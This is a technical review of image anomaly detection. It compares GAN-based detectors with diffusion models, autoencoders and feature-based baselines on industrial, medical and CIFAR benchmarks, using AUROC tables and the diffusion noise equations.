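GANomaly ranked about 25% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1% for PatchCore. Ferrari and colleagues trained GANomaly, DRÆM and GRD-Net for 200 epochs each but don't say that they ran PatchCore themselves, so the small difference between PatchCore and GRD-Net means little. Their manuscript is dated December 2022, although they posted it in 2026.

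GRD-Net's generator is itself a version of GANomaly. The detector trains as follows:

1. Cover irregular patches of a normal image with random coloured noise.
2. Train the generator to rebuild the clean image, with a discriminator and GANomaly's three losses.
3. Give the original and rebuilt images to a segmentation network, which learns to mark the pixels that the noise had covered.
4. Multiply its output by a mask of the region that matters, such as the teeth of a zipper, before computing the loss.

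GANomaly scores an image by the distance between two latent codes, whereas GRD-Net learns which differences between an image and its reconstruction count as defects. Learning this probably explains most of the improvement in AUROC from GANomaly's 0.746 to GRD-Net's 0.995, because DRÆM does the same without a GAN and reaches 0.971. GRD-Net learned faster than DRÆM, with an AUROC of 0.967 on hazelnuts after 10 epochs, compared with 0.731. But its generator also has residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train, so the discriminator may not be the reason it learned faster.

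GAN-based detectors also vary widely on DAGM, a set of textured surfaces with artificial defects. *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images* (2022) lists average AUROCs of 0.575 for f-AnoGAN and 0.558 for a GAN with skip connections, but 0.980 for DRÆM and 0.993 for OCR-GAN, another GAN-based detector. A GAN-based detector can therefore do very well on surface defects, but the original GAN scores did little better than chance.

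### Diffusion reconstruction

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in research on reconstruction. They learn to remove noise from normal images, and a detector can use them in four steps:

1. Train a network on normal images to predict the noise in a noisy copy of each one, at many noise levels.
2. Add noise to the new input x.
3. Remove the noise with the network, usually in several small steps, to get a reconstruction x̂.
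4. Score the input by the difference between x and x̂.

The noisy copy is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. If the network's prediction of the noise is ε̂, solving the same equation for x gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

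Suppose a lesion gives a pixel a brightness of 0.8 where healthy tissue would have 0.5. With ᾱ_t = 0.64 and random noise of 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94. Healthy tissue with noise of 0.9 would give the same value, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. A network trained on healthy scans will tend to predict noise of about 0.9. Removing that much noise gives a brightness of about 0.5, the value for healthy tissue, which leaves a residual of about 0.3.

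With much weaker noise, at ᾱ_t = 0.99, the noisy pixel is about 0.85. Healthy tissue would need noise of about 3.5 standard deviations to reach that value, which almost never happens, so the network will probably leave the lesion in place. Very strong noise destroys the details of healthy tissue along with the lesion. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this pattern in a detector that adds noise to a network's features instead of to pixels. The detector worked best between about the 3rd and 10th of 100 noise levels.

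#### What diffusion fixes

Diffusion models mainly help with poor coverage. Their training loss, like an autoencoder's but unlike a GAN generator's, includes the error on every training image. This fits *CADMA*'s finding that diffusion models have better coverage.

Unlike a GAN reconstruction detector, a diffusion detector needs no latent search or encoder. It starts from a noisy copy of the input that keeps the broad layout, so it can't fail by starting in the wrong part of a latent space. But it has to run a large network many times per image.

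#### What it leaves unsolved

Similar classes remain a problem for diffusion detectors, because the model can turn a noisy image of a truck into a car that matches most of the truck's pixels. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, a pixel-level diffusion detector trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.824 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs.

Diffusion models also don't solve the problem of measuring the difference between an input and its reconstruction. In *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that even perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare how two images look, while detection requires determining whether the input belongs to the distribution of normal data.

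The DDR detector compares the input and its reconstruction inside a classifier trained on the normal classes. It measures how much the classifier's features, and the strength of its response to the known classes, differ between the two images. This closely resembles feature matching, but it uses a classifier in place of the GAN's discriminator, so it requires class labels.

Some diffusion detectors avoid the bias towards plain images. One of them, LMD, hides parts of an image and has a diffusion model fill them in. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* lists LMD's AUROC as 0.992 with CIFAR-10 as normal and SVHN as OOD. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.080 on the same pair.

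### Medical images

*MedIAnomaly* (2024) tested 30 detectors on seven medical datasets, using the same training and test images for every detector, which makes it the fairest comparison in this report between GANs and other detectors. The table includes AutoDDPM, a diffusion detector that finds suspicious regions and regenerates them to fit the rest of the image. The last column shows a detector that fits a Gaussian to the features of a ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on ImageNet, without further training the network on medical images. All figures are AUROCs for whole images.

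| Dataset | f-AnoGAN | GANomaly | AutoDDPM | ResNet-18 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (chest X-rays) | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.836 | 0.870 |
| VinDr-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.747 | 0.629 | 0.694 | 0.674 |
| Brain Tumor (MRI) | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.927 | 0.972 |
| LAG (glaucoma) | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.805 |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 0.739 | 0.634 | 0.737 | 0.717 |
| Camelyon16 (tissue slides) | 0.425 | 0.502 | 0.807 | 0.732 |
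| BraTS2021 (brain tumour MRI) | 0.851 | 0.599 | 0.845 | 0.728 |
| Average | 0.746 | 0.686 | 0.796 | 0.785 |

AutoDDPM averages 0.05 higher than f-AnoGAN, but only because of the tissue slides. Without them, f-AnoGAN averages 0.800 and AutoDDPM 0.794. *MedIAnomaly* attributes the exception to the shapes of cells, which a model has to reproduce accurately before small changes stand out. f-AnoGAN scored 0.425 on the slides, which is below chance, so it gave cancerous tissue lower anomaly scores than healthy tissue more often than not.

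Diffusion isn't reliably better either. AnoDDPM, another diffusion detector, averaged only 0.515 with ordinary Gaussian noise, worse than both GANs. With simplex noise, which varies smoothly across the image and so disturbs larger structures, it averaged 0.687, about the same as GANomaly. The best average among these methods, 0.820, came from an ordinary autoencoder trained and scored with a perceptual distance. The same autoencoder averaged 0.690 with a pixel distance. The way a detector measures differences can therefore matter more than the type of model that makes the reconstruction.

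#### Finding the abnormal pixels

f-AnoGAN does much worse when it has to show where the tumour is. On BraTS2021, *MedIAnomaly* reports these average precisions over all pixels:

| Score | Average precision |
|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.237 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.332 |
| AnoDDPM with simplex noise | 0.534 |
| AutoDDPM | 0.601 |
| Brightness of the scan | 0.630 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.755 |

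f-AnoGAN had a higher AUROC than the plain autoencoder on whole images from this dataset, so its low place in this table needs explaining. Its whole-image score includes discriminator features, while its pixel map uses only the squared pixel error. The features may therefore have done much of the work, which would be a point in favour of feature matching, though *MedIAnomaly* doesn't test them separately. GANomaly is missing from the table because its score gives no map.

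The best-performing detector, a denoising autoencoder, learns to remove patches of coarse noise from healthy scans, and then removes tumours as if they were noise too. Connections that bypass its narrow middle layer preserve the details of healthy tissue. The brightness score outperforms f-AnoGAN and both diffusion detectors even though it requires no training.

*The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) found the same order on brain tumours, with 0.365 for f-AnoGAN, 0.653 for diffusion reconstruction and 0.798 for a simple brightness threshold. These figures shouldn't be compared with those in the table, because this study and *MedIAnomaly* prepared their data differently. Even the brightness score differs by 0.168 between them. f-AnoGAN clearly lost to the plain autoencoder when both ran on the same scans, but comparing its 0.365 here with the autoencoder's 0.332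 in *MedIAnomaly* would suggest that the GAN was better.

Small lesions are even harder to detect. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Images Using Masked Diffusion Model* (2023) reports two measures of how accurately f-AnoGAN marks abnormal pixels. Both were over 22% on brain tumours but about 4% on MSLUB, a set of scans with multiple sclerosis lesions.

#### A discriminator on top of diffusion

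Wan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection*, compare f-AnoGAN with several newer diffusion detectors. On BraTS2021, f-AnoGAN's AUROC of 0.851 is close to the best earlier diffusion result, 0.861. The gap is larger on chest X-rays, at 0.747 against 0.813. f-AnoGAN's averages on these two datasets match those in *MedIAnomaly* to the last printed digit, so they may not be independent measurements.

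Their own detector, DMD, uses a classifier similar to a GAN's discriminator. DMD masks part of a compressed normal image with noise, restores it with a diffusion model, and trains the classifier to tell the original from the restored version. The classifier's output for a new image is the anomaly score. A GAN trains its generator to make this distinction harder, whereas DMD rewards its diffusion model for restorations that the classifier can still tell from the originals.

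DMD reached AUROCs of 0.872 on BraTS2021 and 0.843 on the chest X-rays. When Wan and colleagues replaced the classifier with a summed residual, average precision on BraTS2021 fell from 0.943 to 0.897. As with DisCoPatch, better negative examples may be the reason, since normal scans with small restored areas are probably closer to scans with lesions than images a GAN generates from scratch.

### OOD benchmarks built around classifiers

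The main benchmark for image classifiers barely covers GAN reconstruction. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) supports 40 methods in four groups, all of which add a score to a classifier or change how it is trained. One GAN-based method, OpenGAN, has no result on ImageNet-1K because it "has not shown success" there.

The benchmark also shows why older figures are hard to use. It removes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlap with CIFAR's classes, and it tunes detectors on OOD classes that don't appear in the test. It leaves out a resized version of LSUN because obvious artifacts make those images too easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, OpenMax, an early classifier-based method, has an AUROC of 0.876 on near-OOD images and 0.896 on far-OOD ones. These figures aren't comparable with ALAD's average of 0.607 on CIFAR-10, which comes from one-class tests.

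Yang and colleagues come closer to directly comparing reconstruction scores with classifier scores. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The classifier score is the highest class probability, the simplest baseline.

| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on pixels | 0.973 | 0.682 | 11 |
| Highest class probability | 0.945 | 0.964 | 1,061 |
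| Diffusion on features | 0.989 | 0.998 | 999 |

Pixel reconstruction narrowly beat the classifier on house numbers (SVHN) but did far worse on scenes, so testing on SVHN alone would be misleading. Reconstructing features instead of pixels fixed the poor performance on scenes and was almost 90 times as fast. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it averaged 0.972 over six OOD datasets, against 0.837 for the best classifier-based method.

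That lead may be smaller on harder tests. The six datasets are mostly far-OOD, and one of them is the resized LSUN that *OpenOOD v1.5* rejects. The features also come from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of those features. Still, the experiment suggests that a GAN reconstruction might work better on features than on pixels. DisCoPatch shows that GAN-style training can also compete on some ImageNet-1K tests without reconstruction.

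### Autoencoders share some of the problems

Some failures of GAN scores come from reconstruction itself, so autoencoders share them. An autoencoder can reconstruct outliers well enough that its score misses them, which *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) calls "outlier reconstruction". A well-known example is the bias towards plain images, which can have low reconstruction error even when they are out of distribution.

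Researchers at CMS, a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, want to find jets of particles that might contain dark matter. They don't know exactly what such jets would look like, so they train the out-of-distribution detector only on simulated jets from known physics. An ordinary autoencoder failed because it reconstructed many of the new jets well.

The proposed solution turns the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability:

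$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{\Omega}$$

where Ω makes the probabilities add up to 1. A point with an error of 1 is then e³, or about 20, times as probable as a point with an error of 4. If the autoencoder reproduces some foreign region well, p_θ wrongly gives that region a high probability.

During training, a random walk biased towards low reconstruction errors draws samples from p_θ. An earlier version, the normalised autoencoder, lowers the error on real data and raises it on these samples. These goals compete, and training can be unstable, much like GAN training. The new version minimises the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the real data. If samples collect in a region without real data, the distance grows, and training raises the autoencoder's errors there. CMS reports stable training and strong detection of a wide range of simulated signals. The random walk is needed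 only during training, so it doesn't slow detection.

This trains the detector directly to reject out-of-distribution inputs, whereas AnoGAN and its successors mostly rely on the detector doing so without training for it directly. It needs no examples of the anomalies, but the samples still have to cover the relevant out-of-distribution regions.

#### When better training makes detection worse

De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*, show that some detectors lose their signal as training succeeds. They study networks m(x) trained to match a target T(x) that was fixed in advance, with the remaining error as the anomaly score:

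$$s(x) = \|m(x) - T(x)\|$$

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. As training continues, it may learn to reproduce anomalies as well as normal data, and then every score approaches zero.

De Melo Costa and colleagues prove that a detector's AUROC must fall to 0.5 if it trains on noisy inputs spread over the region where anomalies lie, its network can represent the target, and training reaches a loss of zero, because all scores in that region are then equal. The proof doesn't cover how ordinary autoencoders score inputs outside their normal training data, but AUROC also declined in experiments. During 3,000 epochs of training on fetal heart measurements, AUROC peaked early and then fell by 0.128 for an autoencoder, 0.051 for a method called contraction matching and 0.017 for a flow-based detector.

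Early stopping is hard to rely on because the best epoch varied by more than a factor of 100, depending partly on the random seed. The training loss can't show when to stop, since it keeps falling while detection gets worse. In the contraction-matching detector, errors on new normal data stayed close to those on training data, so this isn't ordinary overfitting, and a validation set of normal data wouldn't reveal the problem.

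An autoencoder that has learned to copy every input gives even anomalies a score of zero. One remedy is to make the score depend on nearby training examples. One version computes a weighted average of the normal examples, with more weight on those closer to the input, and scores the input by its distance from that average. If the normal examples are at 0 and 1 and the input is at 5, a kernel width of 1 gives an average of about 0.99 and a score of about 4.01. This method needs no training, runs on an ordinary processor, and matched established neural detectors on ADBench, a benchmark of 47 tabular datasets. A GAN for tabular data should therefore have to beat this method to justify the extra work of training it.

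The tests didn't include GANs. GANomaly seems the most vulnerable, because it puts a weight of 50 on reproducing the input and has already copied a held-out digit. AnoGAN's residual is less vulnerable because its generator doesn't learn a map from inputs to reconstructions.

### Where GANs still have a use

GANs are fast compared with diffusion on pixels. In *MedIAnomaly*, GANomaly takes about 37 million operations per image and f-AnoGAN 6.9 billion, while AutoDDPM takes at least 55 billion. But speed is a weak reason to choose a GAN over other detectors. The ResNet-18 features take only 1.8 billion operations and beat f-AnoGAN on average. A plain autoencoder takes slightly fewer operations than GANomaly and has almost the same average AUROC.

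GANs also need no class labels, so they can be used when a factory makes a single product, where most classifier-based methods can't. PatchCore and diffusion detectors don't need labels either, but PatchCore needs pretrained features. This makes a GAN more attractive for data unlike the photographs in ImageNet, such as sensor readings, though ImageNet features worked surprisingly well on X-rays and tissue slides.

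A GAN is easiest to justify keeping as one part of a system designed for a narrow task. The GANomaly detector of Akcay and colleagues is easy to try because the open-source library Anomalib still includes it. GRD-Net adapts GANomaly to inspect plastic vials of liquid medicine for defects such as scratches, black spots and floating particles, often only 0.1 to 1 millimetre across. It is hard to write fixed rules for what a good vial looks like because the surface of the liquid changes shape from vial to vial and may have bubbles or drops on it.

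Ferrari and colleagues trained GRD-Net on 230,355 images from a production line. Around the liquid's surface, the best AUROC was 0.981 for whole images and 0.996 for pixels, with an accuracy of 93.2%. This is the strongest evidence here that a GAN-based detector can be useful in practice. But the best values over 30 epochs may overstate its performance, especially if performance can rise and fall during training. An accuracy of 93.2% also means about 7 wrong decisions in every 100, which could mean discarding many good vials.

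*MedIAnomaly* avoids pixel-level AUROC because false alarms barely lower it when nearly all pixels are normal. If a scratch covers 0.1% of an image and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the normal pixels, the falsely flagged area is about ten times the size of the scratch, yet the AUROC can still be above 0.99.

On MVTec AD, PatchCore located defects slightly better than GRD-Net, with an average pixel AUROC of 0.981 against 0.969 over the same four categories. However, GRD-Net can learn which part of an image to inspect. In one example, a zipper had three defects, two of them in the fabric, and GRD-Net marked only the one on the teeth, as intended. This requires someone to draw a mask for each training image, and defects outside the masked area will go unreported. A factory may accept that if the background causes most of its false alarms.
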